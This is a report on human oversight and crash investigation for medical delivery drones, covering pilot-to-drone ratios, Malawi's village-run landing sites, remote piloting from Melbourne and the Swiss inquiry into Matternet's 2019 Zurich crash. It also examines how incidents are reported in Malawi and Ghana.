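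In *Zipline Emphasizes Safety With Its Delivery Drones in Preparation for U.S. Operations*, an IEEE Spectrum interview from around 2019, Zipline's chief executive, Keller Rinaudo, said about one in 1,000 flights in Rwanda ended in a parachute landing. He expected to halve the rate by the end of that year. In most cases, he said, the drone had time to pick a place that was empty and easy to reach. In the rest, it comes down wherever it is, and only the parachute and a route that avoids people protect those below.

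### When an override can work

An override is useful only if:

time before harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act

Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour is 10 kilometres from a storm ahead. It will reach the storm in six minutes. If the pilot takes a minute to notice the storm and another to decide what to do, and the command and the turn take 15 seconds, the drone will turn with nearly four minutes to spare.

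An approaching plane leaves much less time to react. The FAA waivers require enough observers to watch at least two miles of sky around each drone. A plane flying at 200 kilometres per hour and a drone heading towards it would close that gap in under 40 seconds. In that time, the observer has to spot the plane and tell the pilot, the pilot has to choose a manoeuvre, and the drone has to carry it out. The FAA requires a hands-free line on which both people can talk at once, which saves a few seconds. It also requires "sufficient time" to react, but doesn't specify how long that is.

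A drone in free fall from 100 metres hits the ground in about four and a half seconds, so only an automatic system is likely to open a parachute in time.

To intervene, a pilot also needs a display that shows the fault. The display relies on the drone's own sensors, so if the GPS position drifts, the drone may appear to be on its route when it isn't. The waivers therefore require flights to stop as soon as possible if the GPS signal is lost or degraded. If the control link fails, the pilot can neither see nor command the drone, so the 2025 waiver requires each drone to have an independent flight termination system. Even when a drone carries a parachute, the pilot may have no way to intervene, as in the 2019 Zurich crash.

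Giving the pilot more control doesn't always make flights safer. A nervous pilot could deploy the parachute and drop a working drone onto a road when its software would have flown it home. For faults that develop within seconds, improving the drone's automatic fallback is usually better than adding another manual control. Pilots are more useful for slower problems that the sensors miss, such as a crowd reported at the delivery site.

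### How many drones one person supervises

There is little public evidence about staffing at Zipline's African centres. *Zipline (drone delivery company)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes one remote pilot at each distribution centre monitoring every drone in flight. If a drone leaves every 50 seconds in Rwanda, as the company's director there says, and a round trip takes an hour, about 72 are in the air at once. One pilot at each of the country's two centres would then be monitoring an average of 36. A ministry could find the actual number of drones per pilot by asking for the staff roster and flight log for the same day.

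The American figures are easier to find, but they vary widely. The 2024 waiver allows one pilot to fly up to 35 drones, while the 2025 waiver allows ten, requires the pilot to be inside the operating area, and keeps the public out of it. Neither waiver allows paid deliveries. In slides for an aviation event in May 2026, Zipline (2026) listed a ratio of 100 drones per pilot among the key approvals for its US service. These limits apply to different operations, so they don't show a trend.

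The number of drones each operator supervises may soon rise. An operator with an FAA waiver might manage a handful at once today but 100 or 200 under the proposed Part 108 rules, according to AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026). The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rules, which were still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

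The proposal would also make an operations supervisor responsible for the whole service and have flight coordinators oversee the aircraft. Neither role would require a remote pilot certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that drones carry nobody who could take control, so the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention.

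African authorities don't have to follow the FAA, but they should expect companies to cite it. In the same slides, Zipline asked regulators for flexibility on human supervision and for approvals that let a few pilots share many aircraft.

### A workload sum, and what breaks it

Suppose one pilot supervises 24 drones. Each raises an alert once every ten hours on average, and each alert takes two minutes to handle. While the pilot deals with one drone, the other 23 keep flying, and the expected number of alerts from them in those two minutes is:

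23 × 1/10 × 2/60 = 0.077

If alerts arrive at random and independently, the chance that at least one more arrives while the pilot is handling the first is 1 − e^(−0.077), or about 7%. The pilot would handle about 19 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and a new alert would interrupt an earlier one once or twice. The table gives the same calculation for other ratios.

| Drones per pilot | Alerts in an eight-hour shift | Chance of a second alert during the first | Share of the shift spent on alerts |
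|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3% | 3% |
| 24 | 19 | 7% | 8% |
| 35 | 28 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 80 | 28% | 33% |
| 200 | 160 | 48% | 67% |

A pilot supervising 200 drones would take about two minutes on average to get to an alert. That delay adds to the time needed for an override, so the pilot might be too late to solve a problem they could have solved when supervising ten drones.

These alert rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If each drone raised an alert only once every 100 hours, a pilot with 200 drones would be less busy than the pilot with 24 in the example. Zipline could be right that one person can supervise 100. But an operator can also reduce alerts by making the alert system less sensitive, and a pilot who rarely handles alerts gets out of practice. An authority asked to approve more drones per pilot should ask for the alert log, including how long each alert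 went unanswered.

The calculation doesn't hold in a storm, because the alerts are no longer independent. If a storm front reaches all 24 drones within a minute, the pilot needs 48 minutes to handle them at two minutes each, and the last drone waits 46 minutes. Bimpe, a member of Zipline's operations team, says the battery lasts 130 minutes, 30 more than the longest flight. A drone that had to circle near the end of a long trip could run out of power before the pilot got to it. A single command that recalls every drone would help, if the base can catch them quickly enough.

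A network outage is worse, because the pilot can't send any commands. Every affected drone starts its lost-link procedure at about the same time, and several may head for the same place. The FAA's 2024 waiver requires the operator to plan routes so that a fault doesn't spread to other aircraft. Before approving a higher ratio, an authority could test this by having the operator cut the link to a whole group of drones, first in simulation and then over empty land.

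### Malawi, 2019 to 2020: from trained operators to villagers

Higher ratios save money at the control centre, but a drone that lands at a clinic also needs someone there to keep people and animals away. A project around Lake Malawi, funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), gradually transferred that work from trained operators to local people. *Drones in International Development*, by Dubin, Greve and Triche, gives the project's own account.

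The drones carried medicines, vaccines and laboratory samples to and from the district hospital in Nkhata Bay, on the lake's western shore. Before deliveries began, the team spent a week and a half testing in Malawi's drone corridor and showed the aviation department a flight of more than 40 kilometres. It then made progressively longer flights, starting with short ones, until the drones could reach Likoma Island, about an hour away. The routes ran mostly over water and avoided populated areas.

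In June and July 2019, trained operators stood at both ends of the route and could take manual control if a person or an animal wandered onto the landing area. Local staff worked beside them, learning to run checklists, track flights and fly cheap practice drones. One trainee, who had a degree in aerospace engineering, learned to control the delivery drone near the ground under a licensed pilot's supervision.

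The operators talked to air traffic control through a WhatsApp group that also included the aviation department and pilots of ordinary aircraft. They used it to request flight approvals and learn about planes arriving or leaving. Health workers used set WhatsApp messages to order medicines and to confirm that the landing area was clear. WhatsApp was sensible for planning because it was cheap and people could see the same message, but it is a poor way to warn a pilot about a plane 40 seconds away, because nobody can be sure the pilot has read the message. After a forced landing or mechanical failure, the project's staff telephoned the aviation department.

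Stationing a trained operator at every clinic would have cost too much, so in August the project added Chizumulu Island without one. A drone pilot visited, chose a landing site and trained two people, a community health worker and a respected resident, so that flights could continue if either was away. They cleared the site, unloaded and reloaded the drone, checked it for damage, and messaged the pilot in Nkhata Bay when it was ready to leave.

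The last phase began in November, when Swoop Aero took over the flights. Health workers or other villagers could now start the return flight by pressing a button on a simple interface. The network grew from two sites to seven, and adding a site took a day or two instead of weeks. Over the whole project, trained local helpers attended 74% of landings while a licensed pilot monitored the drone remotely.

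With this change, a village helper could quickly and reliably keep a drone on the ground by not pressing the button. But if a goat ran under a descending drone, the helper could only chase the goat away or message the pilot, whereas the operator on Likoma in June could have taken the controls. The new arrangement therefore depended on clearing the site before the drone arrived and on the software handling anything that went wrong afterwards.

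The project also depended on very few people. Four of the lakeside villages had only one trained helper each, without the backup arranged on Chizumulu. If a helper ran out of mobile data, the team could not schedule a flight. Dubin and colleagues write that local staff took part in every item on the flight checklists, but the project always needed at least one foreign staff member because it found no Malawian with the required licence. On Likoma, the rules still required someone with a radio licence even after the local airline suspended its flights to the island.

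The project reported no injuries or damage to private property. It is unclear whether it completed 428 flights or scheduled 428 and completed 401, because Dubin and colleagues report both. Either way, the drones flew for fewer than 430 hours. That is enough flying time to show that villagers could do the work, but far too little to compare the accident rates of the two arrangements.

### Piloting Malawi's drones from Melbourne

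In January 2020, Swoop Aero began a second service in southern Malawi, paid for by UNICEF and British aid. When the pandemic began, many of its staff left the country. The company kept flying with a system that let pilots at its Melbourne headquarters control the drones, according to Swoop Aero's *Strengthening health supply chains in Malawi*.

Frontier Tech Hub's *Delivering medical supplies with sustained UAV Operations in Malawi*, from the British programme that supported the trial, reports that newly trained local pilots also flew, delivering emergency supplies during the lockdown. It calls the remote piloting successful but keeps local piloting as the goal. Swoop Aero (2021) reported having ten full-time staff in Malawi by November 2021, two of them pilots. Neither organisation reports how often the link to Melbourne failed or whether a pilot there ever had to override a drone.

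For a clinic cut off by a lockdown, a pilot in Australia was clearly better than no delivery. But the arrangement left people in Malawi with less control over a drone once it was flying. A helper could still stop it from taking off, but an air traffic controller who wanted it out of the way had to reach someone in Australia, where it is eight or nine in the evening when it is noon in Malawi. Relying on every network between the two countries to work is a bigger problem than the signal delay, which is usually a fraction of a second.

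Distance also weakens oversight after a flight. A Malawian inspector can't walk into a control room in Melbourne, and a Malawian court would struggle to make a pilot there give evidence. UPS Flight Forward asked the FAA to let its pilots move to Kentucky and fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio from there, but those pilots would still answer to the same national regulator. A country that allows piloting from abroad can reduce the problem by requiring a named person within its borders who can order flights to stop, and by testing that the order works when the international connection is down.

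### Who else can stop a flight

Air traffic control usually has the strongest reason to stop a drone in flight. Even with the direct telephone line that Rwanda requires, a controller's request goes through the company, so any delay in answering the phone delays the override.

The FAA's waivers allow the regulator to cancel or delay any flight if people are in danger or the operator breaks the conditions, and to withdraw permission for the whole service at any time. Zipline also lets aviation authorities watch its flights live, according to Bimpe. But an official who sees a drone off course still has to call the operator.

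A health ministry can stop ordering or suspend the contract, but neither step is fast enough to affect a drone already in the air. A clinic that receives parachute drops has no launch button like the one in Malawi, but its staff can warn the operator about a crowd when the operator calls to announce the delivery. The operator should give staff a phone number that someone answers during every flight and tell them plainly that they may ask for a drone to turn back.

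All these people depend on the operator to carry out the order. If the operator's control room has lost power or its link to the drones, they can do little except wait for the automatic fallbacks. Giving air traffic control its own command to land the fleet would remove that dependence, but it would also give a hacker or a mistaken official another way to bring down every drone.

Stopping new launches is simpler, but by Bimpe's figures, drones already in the air may need up to 100 minutes to finish their flights. Hospitals may also be waiting for blood that will no longer arrive. Someone other than the pilot has to call them immediately so they can send a car.

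## Investigating a crash: the Zurich accident and company inquiries

When a delivery drone crashes, the operator usually knows the most about it, because it holds the flight data and employs the engineers who can interpret them. It also has the most to lose from the findings. Many countries therefore have a separate state body investigate the causes. This safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame or liability.

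The fullest public example is the investigation of a drone that crashed in Zurich on 9 May 2019 while Matternet was flying it for Swiss Post. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) approved its *Final Report No. 2390* in June 2023. The case is useful because the STSB published the whole chain of events in enough detail for outsiders to check its work. But Switzerland is a rich country with its own forensic laboratories, so the case is weak evidence of how an authority in Malawi or Ghana would cope with a crash.

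### From take-off to impact

The drone had delivered blood samples to a university campus and was flying back to the hospital empty. The flight lasted 73 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:37:35 | The drone takes off |
| 10:38:22 | All three motion sensors begin to record growing vibration |
| 10:38:24 | One sensor's readings suddenly diverge from the other two |
| 10:38:46 | The flight termination system stops the motors and releases the parachute, about 100 metres above the ground |
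| 10:38:48 | The drone hits the forest floor |

The parachute came out as intended, but its cord ran over a sharp edge where it was tied to the frame. When the canopy opened, the jolt pulled the cord against the edge, which cut into the cord and made it snap. Searchers found the parachute in the trees 330 metres away.

A forest playgroup was about 50 metres from the crash site. Two kindergarten teachers watched the drone fall, and neither they nor the children heard its warning alarm. Nobody was hurt, largely by luck. The drone had been moving at about 15 metres per second, so a shutdown three or four seconds earlier or later would have moved the crash site by about 50 metres, though not necessarily towards the children.

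### Why the drone shut itself down

Each of the three sensors measured acceleration and rotation, but the software could use only two at a time. It estimated the drone's movement separately from each of those two and triggered the flight termination system if the estimates diverged too much.

Matternet had built its software on an open-source version from May 2017 that could make only two estimates. The software could detect when the two disagreed, but could not identify which was wrong. Newer versions could make a third estimate, which would usually resolve the disagreement because the estimate that differs from the other two is probably the faulty one.

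Matternet therefore had to choose a pair of sensors in advance. The default pair was the first and second, but the company had chosen the first and third. STSB considered this reasonable because the first and third had agreed in test flights in January 2019, while the second deviated. On the day of the crash, the third deviated and the first and second agreed. STSB could make this comparison only because it found the January flight logs in a trash folder on the drone's memory card.

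The drone's mounting protected two of its sensors from vibration but not the third. STSB could not tell from the logs which number belonged to which sensor, and Matternet had updated its software between January and May. The same unprotected sensor may have been the odd one out both times, with only its number changing, though STSB does not discuss this explanation for the switch. If it is correct, the update made a previously sensible setting a bad one.

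Nobody knows what started the vibration. STSB thought the most likely cause was either something external, such as a bird strike, or earlier damage to a propeller. One propeller blade was never found. STSB ruled out the wind, which was light, and an overload, because the motors were drawing about 30 amps, compared with up to 40 on the outbound flight.

### What the pilot could have done

The remote pilot, whom the STSB calls the flight director, could see the drone's GPS data, the weather and nearby air traffic. The display did not show the vibration, so the pilot had no reason to act before the motors stopped, and no command could help afterwards.

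The vibration lasted 24 seconds before the shutdown, but the display did not let the pilot see it and respond. A pilot who could see it, and who took ten seconds to notice it and ten to decide what to do, would have had just enough time to command the drone to land. The command might not have saved the drone, because the vibration was already disrupting its flight control.

### An impact that came too soon

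One detail in the timeline doesn't fit. Even without air resistance, a fall from 100 metres should have taken:

√(2 × 100 / 9.81) ≈ 4.5 seconds

According to the log, the fall lasted at most two seconds, in which an object dropped from rest covers about 20 metres. To cover 100 metres in that time, the drone would have had to be descending at about 40 metres per second when its motors stopped, which is faster than its maximum permitted speed. Hitting a treetop would explain the difference only if the tree was about 80 metres tall.

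The recorded height or at least one of the two times must therefore be wrong. The legally binding German version, STSB's *Schlussbericht SUI-9903*, has the same figures, so this isn't a translation error. The mismatch is a reason for caution about the exact height and timing, but not about whether the cord was cut, since investigators could examine it. STSB should have explained the mismatch.

### How hard a parachute landing would have been

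If the cord had held, the drone would still have landed with some force. STSB calculated its energy from its mass and its speed under the parachute, which Matternet put at 3 to 5 metres per second. For a fully loaded drone of 13.2 kilograms at the top of that range:

½ × 13.2 × 5² = 165 joules

An empty drone weighs 11.2 kilograms and falls more slowly, at about 4.6 metres per second:

½ × 11.2 × 4.6² ≈ 118 joules

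Both figures exceed 80 joules, the customary limit for a fatal injury, as well as the 15 and 34 joules that American rules have since set for small drones flying over people. If the empty drone had fallen freely from 100 metres, it would have hit the ground with about 11,000 joules, minus the energy lost to air resistance. The parachute was therefore still by far the most important protection for people below.

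The Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), the Swiss regulator, disputed the 80-joule limit. In its reply to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 587* (2023), it argued that the limit comes from research on bullets, which concentrate their energy on a small point. The limit also refers to the energy a person absorbs, which can be much less than the total energy of a drone that glances off a shoulder. Regulators now prefer injury scales from car-crash research.

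FOCA is right that 118 joules from a wide plastic drone is not the same as 118 joules from a bullet. But it did not estimate how badly this drone would injure someone, which is what people under the route would want to know. A larger parachute would have reduced the landing energy, which is inversely proportional to the parachute's area for a given weight. About 50% more area would have brought the empty drone down to 80 joules, and a loaded drone would have needed about twice the original area. But a slower drone drifts further in the wind.

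The alarm matters more when a drone descends by parachute than when it is in free fall. At 4.6 metres per second, a drone takes about 22 seconds to descend 100 metres, long enough for an adult to move a group of children. FOCA replied to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 554* (2019) that the alarm was not meant to warn people about a drone in free fall. STSB was not convinced, because people need to be able to hear an alarm however fast the drone is falling.

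### Would six rotors have been safer?

The drone had four rotors and could not stay in the air if one failed. STSB recommended a design with more, and supported this with a short calculation. It assumed that each motor unit fails once in 1,600 hours on average. With four units, any of which can bring the drone down, the chance of a total failure in an hour is:

4 × 1/1,600 = 1/400

A drone with six rotors can lose one and keep flying, so a total failure requires two. STSB multiplied the chance that any of the six fails by the chance that any of the other five does:

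6/1,600 × 5/1,600 = 30/2,560,000 = 1/85,333

This calculation counts every pair of motors twice, once as A and B and again as B and A. Six motors make only 15 pairs, so the answer should be 15/2,560,000, or 1 in 170,667. STSB also notes that a six-rotor drone can survive losing two rotors that are not next to each other. Only six of the 15 pairs are neighbours, so the chance of losing two neighbouring rotors is 1 in 426,667. Two failures on the same trip would be rarer still for flights that last minutes rather than an hour.

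A larger problem is that STSB assumed the motors fail independently. A bird, a bad batch of parts or water in the electronics can stop several at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one motor failure in 100 has a cause that brings down the whole drone. With six motors, one fails every 267 hours on average, so such a cause would bring down a drone about once in 26,667 hours. That is 16 times as often as two neighbouring motors would fail by coincidence.

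| Design and assumption | Flight hours per total failure |
|---|---|
| Four rotors | 400 |
| Six rotors, STSB's calculation | 85,333 |
| Six rotors, each pair counted once | 170,667 |
| Six rotors, only neighbouring pairs fatal | 426,667 |
| The same, plus a shared cause in 1% of motor failures | about 25,000 |

In its reply to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 591* (2023), FOCA rejected the recommendation partly because the calculation behind it ignores shared causes of motor failure. That criticism is correct, but six rotors would still be more reliable than four unless shared causes accounted for at least two-thirds of all motor failures.

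FOCA had better arguments. More motors make a drone more complex and harder to maintain, and a rule requiring them conflicts with performance-based regulation. It is also unclear whether two extra rotors would have prevented this crash. They might have helped the drone cope with a damaged propeller, but the software would still have stopped all the motors if the sensors had disagreed. According to FOCA's *SR 591* (2025), STSB and FOCA agreed to close the matter in December 2024, with no further action planned.

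### An almost identical drone in January

Matternet had lost a nearly identical drone 15 weeks earlier. On 25 January 2019, that drone was carrying blood samples across Lake Zurich when it lost its GPS signal. After five seconds without a position, it stopped its motors and released its parachute. The pilot saw an alert that the parachute had fired but could not intervene. The drone hit the water at about 4 metres per second and sank. The samples survived, and nobody was hurt.

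STSB's *Summarischer Bericht* (summary report), completed on 11 April 2019, found that a short circuit had very probably cut power to the GPS receiver. Two pins in a connector that Matternet had modified were very close together, and some moisture may have got in. Investigators could not recover the detailed flight log because the memory cards had failed, so they relied on the less detailed data that the drone had sent to the operator every second.

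STSB also noticed that the drone went straight from normal flight to cutting its motors, without first trying to hover or land, which was a much broader weakness than the connector. The drone could do this if it lost the GPS signal, tilted too far, sank too fast or strayed more than 100 metres from the route. The pilot could not release the parachute manually. If the drone lost its mobile phone link, it flew on to its destination, which could leave the pilot unable to intervene for seven or eight minutes.

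STSB questioned whether a purely automatic parachute was sensible but made no recommendation, because drone rules and technology were changing quickly. Swiss Post (2019), however, announced that the safety mechanisms had "worked flawlessly" and that flights would resume on 15 April. Matternet had duplicated the GPS receiver, the compass and their power supply, and FOCA had approved the changes.

These repairs made the January failure much less likely to recur, but the drone could still shut down immediately after a fault. Twenty-four days after flights resumed, a different fault triggered the same response, and this time the parachute failed. In June 2023, STSB finally recommended a controlled way to end a flight before the parachute opens. An earlier recommendation would probably have come too late to prevent the May crash, which happened only four weeks after the report on the January failure,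 but it could have changed the design years sooner.

In the January wreck, the parachute's jolt had broken a piece out of the drone's casing near the cord. STSB correctly took this as evidence that the parachute had slowed the fall. In hindsight, the damage was also a reason to look closely at the parachute's attachment.

### A safety bulletin in an online forum

In mid-April 2019, the company that made the drone's flight controller issued a safety bulletin on its online discussion forum after finding a fault in the sensors of some recent controllers. On 2 May, a week before the Zurich crash, it added an instruction directly relevant to Matternet's sensor setting, which was to use all three sensors so that the software could isolate a false signal.

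The company kept rewriting the same post. At first, it told owners of this type of controller not to fly and to check back often because the notice would change several times a day. By 27 April, it was allowing flights under certain conditions, including not flying over people. A notice on another forum, *SB02 service Bulletin for cubes* (2019), mentioned that there were conditions but referred readers to the first forum for details.

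Matternet told the STSB that the bulletin did not apply to its controller. The bulletin covered controllers bought from January 2019, and Matternet had bought this one in late 2018. The maker later extended the advice to controllers of any age but did not date the change. Matternet therefore had no clear duty to act before the crash, although a company flying over a city might have asked whether an older controller could have the same fault.

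Matternet could not have followed the bulletin quickly either. Its software could not make three estimates, so the company would have had to move to a newer version and test it again. STSB says only version 3.6.12 made the drone properly resilient to a bad sensor. The maker was still recommending version 3.6.10 in late July, so the full fix apparently did not exist on the day of the crash.

STSB concluded that a discussion forum is the wrong place for safety instructions. In crewed aviation, manufacturers usually publish a numbered and dated list of bulletins. STSB advised drone component makers to do the same, to show when they revise a bulletin, and to tell operators promptly, as FOCA's *SA 44* (2025) sets out. The advice is not binding, and many component makers are small electronics firms outside the regulator's authority.

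STSB also asked FOCA to make sure operators follow such bulletins. FOCA replied to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 588* (2023) that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for checking drone designs and that the operator must keep its aircraft airworthy. FOCA now checks for bulletins when it reviews manuals and audits operators. An African authority that approves a drone built on similar parts could ask the operator for a list of every safety-critical component, the bulletins that apply to each, and the name of the employee who looks for new ones.

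### What the regulator and Matternet changed

STSB raised the most urgent problems in an interim report, *Zwischenbericht der Schweizerischen Sicherheitsuntersuchungsstelle SUST über den Unfall der Drohne M2 V9*, which it approved 39 days after the crash. The report explained how the cord had failed and made the first two of seven recommendations.

| No. | What STSB wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
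| 553 | A parachute attachment that can bear the load | Implemented by order of FOCA |
| 554 | An alarm that people on the ground can hear | Partly implemented; Matternet fitted a louder one by choice |
| 587 | A parachute landing without a risk of serious injury | Marked as implemented; FOCA pointed to its approval process |
| 588 | Operators that follow safety bulletins | Marked as implemented; FOCA checks manuals and carries out audits |
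| 589 | A controlled end to the flight before the parachute opens | Marked as implemented; FOCA pointed to its approval process |
| 590 | No take-off in unsuitable weather | Marked as implemented; FOCA pointed to its approval process |
| 591 | A design that can survive a motor failure | Not implemented |

The recommendations described as "implemented" had very different results. For the one on the parachute, FOCA ordered physical changes to every Matternet drone. For three others, it argued that the SORA risk assessment already dealt with the problem. That was a fair reply on the weather, because STSB had found that the weather played no part in the crash, as FOCA pointed out in response to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 590* (2023). It was less satisfactory on the missing step before the parachute, because FOCA's response to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 589* (2023) listed the safety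 objectives an operator has to meet but did not describe any change to this drone.

Matternet removed the sharp edges, covered the remaining contact points with steel and added a second cord. It also fitted a 100-decibel siren that sounds continuously. FOCA also required regular parachute inspections and a parachute that met an international standard, F3322. The standard was published eight months before the crash and already required makers to protect parachute lines from sharp edges. The drone's top speed fell from 20 to 16 metres per second.

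Matternet changed the sensor setting too, but to a different one from the bulletin's. It switched back to the first and second sensors, both of which it described as protected from vibration, and kept the third as a backup. This should make a false disagreement less likely, but software that compares only two sensors still can't identify which is wrong. Matternet's list of changes includes neither a manual parachute release nor a controlled landing before the parachute opens, though the company says the list is incomplete.

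### Finding causes without assigning blame

STSB's reports open with a statement that the investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents and it does not determine blame or liability. This follows the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. People are more likely to admit a mistake if the investigator is not collecting evidence to punish them. Anyone seeking compensation has to make a separate civil claim.

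The approach seems to have encouraged candour in Zurich. In its reply to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 553* (2019), FOCA acknowledged that the drone relied on a single cord and that both Matternet and FOCA's own reviewers had missed this weakness. A regulator expecting a lawsuit might have worded its reply more carefully. Matternet was also frank at first, calling the parachute's failure "a clear failure of our safety mechanisms", according to Airscope's *Crash Near Children Leads Swiss Post and Matternet to Suspend Drone Delivery*.

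An investigator can ask why people missed something without assigning blame. STSB explained thoroughly how the edge cut the cord, but its findings do not mention the design review that should have caught the edge. Other regulators could have learned from knowing whether FOCA's engineers inspected the attachment during that review or relied on Matternet's documents.

STSB cannot order changes. It sends recommendations to FOCA, which must report what it has done or explain why it decided not to act. The government department above FOCA can then order FOCA to comply. STSB publishes the replies, so anyone can see that FOCA admitted one mistake, disputed the energy limit and rejected the extra rotors. Other countries could copy this arrangement cheaply, since it needs little more than a deadline for replies and a public web page.

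STSB's independence is harder to copy. If the authority that approved a drone also investigates its crash, it has to look for its own mistakes. A small country could ask a neighbour's investigators to lead the inquiry, or at least to examine the approval.

### Inquiries that companies run themselves

Swiss Post stopped all drone flights after the May crash and appointed a board of aviation specialists to review safety. The board had access to Matternet's processes and documents, and its review took about five months. According to Swiss Post, the board concluded that safety standards had been high even before the two accidents and saw no reason to keep the drones grounded. Flights restarted in Lugano on 27 January 2020. Test flights on the Zurich route were due to follow that August, on a path that Swiss Post had moved further east over the forest (Swiss Post, 2020).

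The board's praise is hard to reconcile with a parachute that relied on one unprotected cord. Its recommendations were more useful. The board recommended that Swiss Post have the right to get information from Matternet and to audit it, and that Matternet hire a head of safety. It is easier to agree on these terms in a contract before the first flight than after a crash.

In a March 2025 test, a Zipline drone became unstable after engineers cut power to one motor. Zipline investigated the problem alone and has published an unusually detailed account of its inquiry. The drone landed shortly before 6 pm on 24 March, and within a couple of hours engineers had traced the problem to the software that controls its movements. They reproduced the instability in simulation and found that making some corrections only every 200 milliseconds stopped it.

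The new code was ready for testing by 11 am the next day. That evening, the team repeated the original flight and again cut power to a motor, and the drone stayed stable. According to Zipline, the new software had been used in more than 1,000 test flights by the afternoon of 27 March, and the company added it to the code for its commercial drones.

No state investigation could match Zipline's three-day turnaround, and most would never examine a parachute landing at a test site. Zipline's engineers had written the software, could repeat the test flight, and could send the correction to every drone. Their case was also much easier than STSB's, which involved a smashed drone, a missing propeller blade and an unknown cause. Zipline's engineers knew what had started the problem because they had caused it themselves, and their aircraft had landed on a safety barrier with its data intact.

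Outsiders have to take most of Zipline's account on trust. The company doesn't say how many of the 1,000 flights included a motor failure, the only situation that tests the repair. Even if all of them did and none went wrong, the fault could still appear in up to one motor failure in about 330, by the same statistical rule that applies to crash rates. Zipline writes that the problem has not come back, but it hasn't published the flight logs that would show this. It also chose which failure to describe, and because the article ends by inviting readers to apply for a job, the company had a reason to leave out failures that took months to explain or were never explained.

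Regulators can have both a fast company inquiry and a slow independent one. Matternet could repair its parachute while STSB was still investigating because STSB held the wreck and the data. An authority with few engineers could require, as a condition of the permit, that the operator keep every flight log, send a copy to someone outside the company within a day of any crash or parachute landing, and leave the wreck alone until an investigator releases it. The company could then start repairs the same day, and an outside engineer could check them months later.

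## Reporting incidents and judging the safety record

A delivery service with no reported injuries may be very safe, or people may not be reporting them. To tell which, outsiders need a record they can check. In Africa, medical drone operators and their partners hold most of the information, while the public sees press statements, local news and a little academic research.

### The known incidents

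Most of the publicly reported incidents happened in Malawi, where many companies came to test their drones. Two news reports cover a 2018 crash in the capital. Nyasa Times' *Test flight drone crashes carrying blood samples in Lilongwe* quotes the police, and Malawi24's *Drone crash under probe* (2018) quotes the health ministry. A project partner described a forced landing the following year in *Innovation According to Plan* (Defawe, 2019). The ethicist Ning Wang interviewed officials, health workers, technicians and villagers about a project on Lake Malawi, and published the results in *“Killing Two Birds with One Stone”?* (2020) and *“As It Is Africa, It Is Ok”?* (2021). Coverage of the best-known case in Ghana began with GhanaWeb's *Zipline medical drone crashes in Dawu* (2020).

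| Date | Place | What happened | Reported harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Malawi | A newly arrived company's drone crashed | One villager injured | Wang |
| 18 April 2018 | Lilongwe, Malawi | A drone carrying blood samples fell from about 60 metres | None | Nyasa Times |
| March 2019 | Malawi | GPS jamming made the pilots land early | None | Defawe |
| 2019 or early 2020 | Lake Malawi | Wind brought a drone down in the water | No injury reported | Wang |
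| 2019 or early 2020 | An island in Lake Malawi | A drone went out of control and fell burning | No injury reported | Wang |
| February 2020 | Dawu, Ghana | A drone came down by parachute | None | GhanaWeb |

There are also accounts of the two minor accidents in the Vanuatu trial by Wingcopter and Swoop Aero. Similar accounts from Nigeria and Kenya are hard to find, either because incidents there are rare or because they are rarely made public.

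The table must leave out many incidents. It lists only one parachute landing, but Zipline's chief executive once gave a rate of one per 1,000 flights for Rwanda. Even at half that rate, two million deliveries would have produced about 1,000 parachute landings, most of them presumably harmless.

Newspapers are unlikely to fill the gap. *Technological innovation in healthcare*, an analysis of online news about medical drones in Ghana, found that coverage relied largely on official sources, particularly the government and Zipline. Some stories are also invented. In January 2019, a website reported that a drone flying between two hospitals in Accra had crashed in neighboring Togo, a story that Lead Stories' *Fake News* identified as a hoax.

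### What happened in Lilongwe

The Lilongwe crash shows that an accident can leave little on record even when the authorities respond well. Four days before the crash, Malawi's health ministry had told the public to expect flights between 18 and 24 April, according to VillageReach's *The Malawi Ministry of Health notifies the public of humanitarian drone flights* (2018). On the first day, a drone made by the American company Vayu left a health centre at 3:16 pm with samples for the national blood service and crashed in a maize field about four minutes later. Police and medical teams were already at the health centre, and the ministry said the cargo went back to the blood service in good condition.

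The police told Nyasa Times that the drone had "lost attitude". In aviation, attitude means an aircraft's tilt, so this would suggest that the drone could no longer keep itself level. But the word may be a misprint for "altitude", which would mean only that the drone fell. The ministry suspended the flights and promised to work with its partners to find the cause, but it does not appear to have published the result, which would have settled the question. The ministry was also running the test, so it was investigating its own project.

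In March 2019, VillageReach and the manufacturer NextWing were flying oxytocin, a drug that controls bleeding after childbirth, when someone or something jammed the GPS signal. The pilots landed the drone while it still had enough power to do so safely. They tracked it to an unpopulated place, and the oxytocin survived. Defawe, who managed VillageReach's drone programme, wrote that the flight had not gone as planned but that the fail-safes had worked exactly as intended. NextWing went back to the test corridor to work on its hardware and software. Defawe did not identify the source of the jamming, which other operators flying nearby would have needed to know.

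### Two accounts of the Lake Malawi project

Wang does not name the Lake Malawi project, but its islands, dates and contractors match those of the USAID-funded project. The same flights therefore have two independent accounts, which leave very different impressions.

USAID's *Drones in Development*, the project's own report by Dubin and colleagues, classifies failures as hardware, software, procedural or environmental in its section on managing incidents. A software failure might happen, for instance, if only some of the drones received an upgrade. Staff kept a fire extinguisher and a first aid kit on site, and reported no injuries or damage to private property.

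Twenty-seven of the 428 scheduled flights did not go as planned. The report attributes this to bad weather, mechanical failure, poor mobile coverage, conflicts with ordinary aircraft and missed time slots. It does not break the total down by cause or give a number of crashes alongside these figures. The 27 could include both flights cancelled because of rain and flights that ended in the lake.

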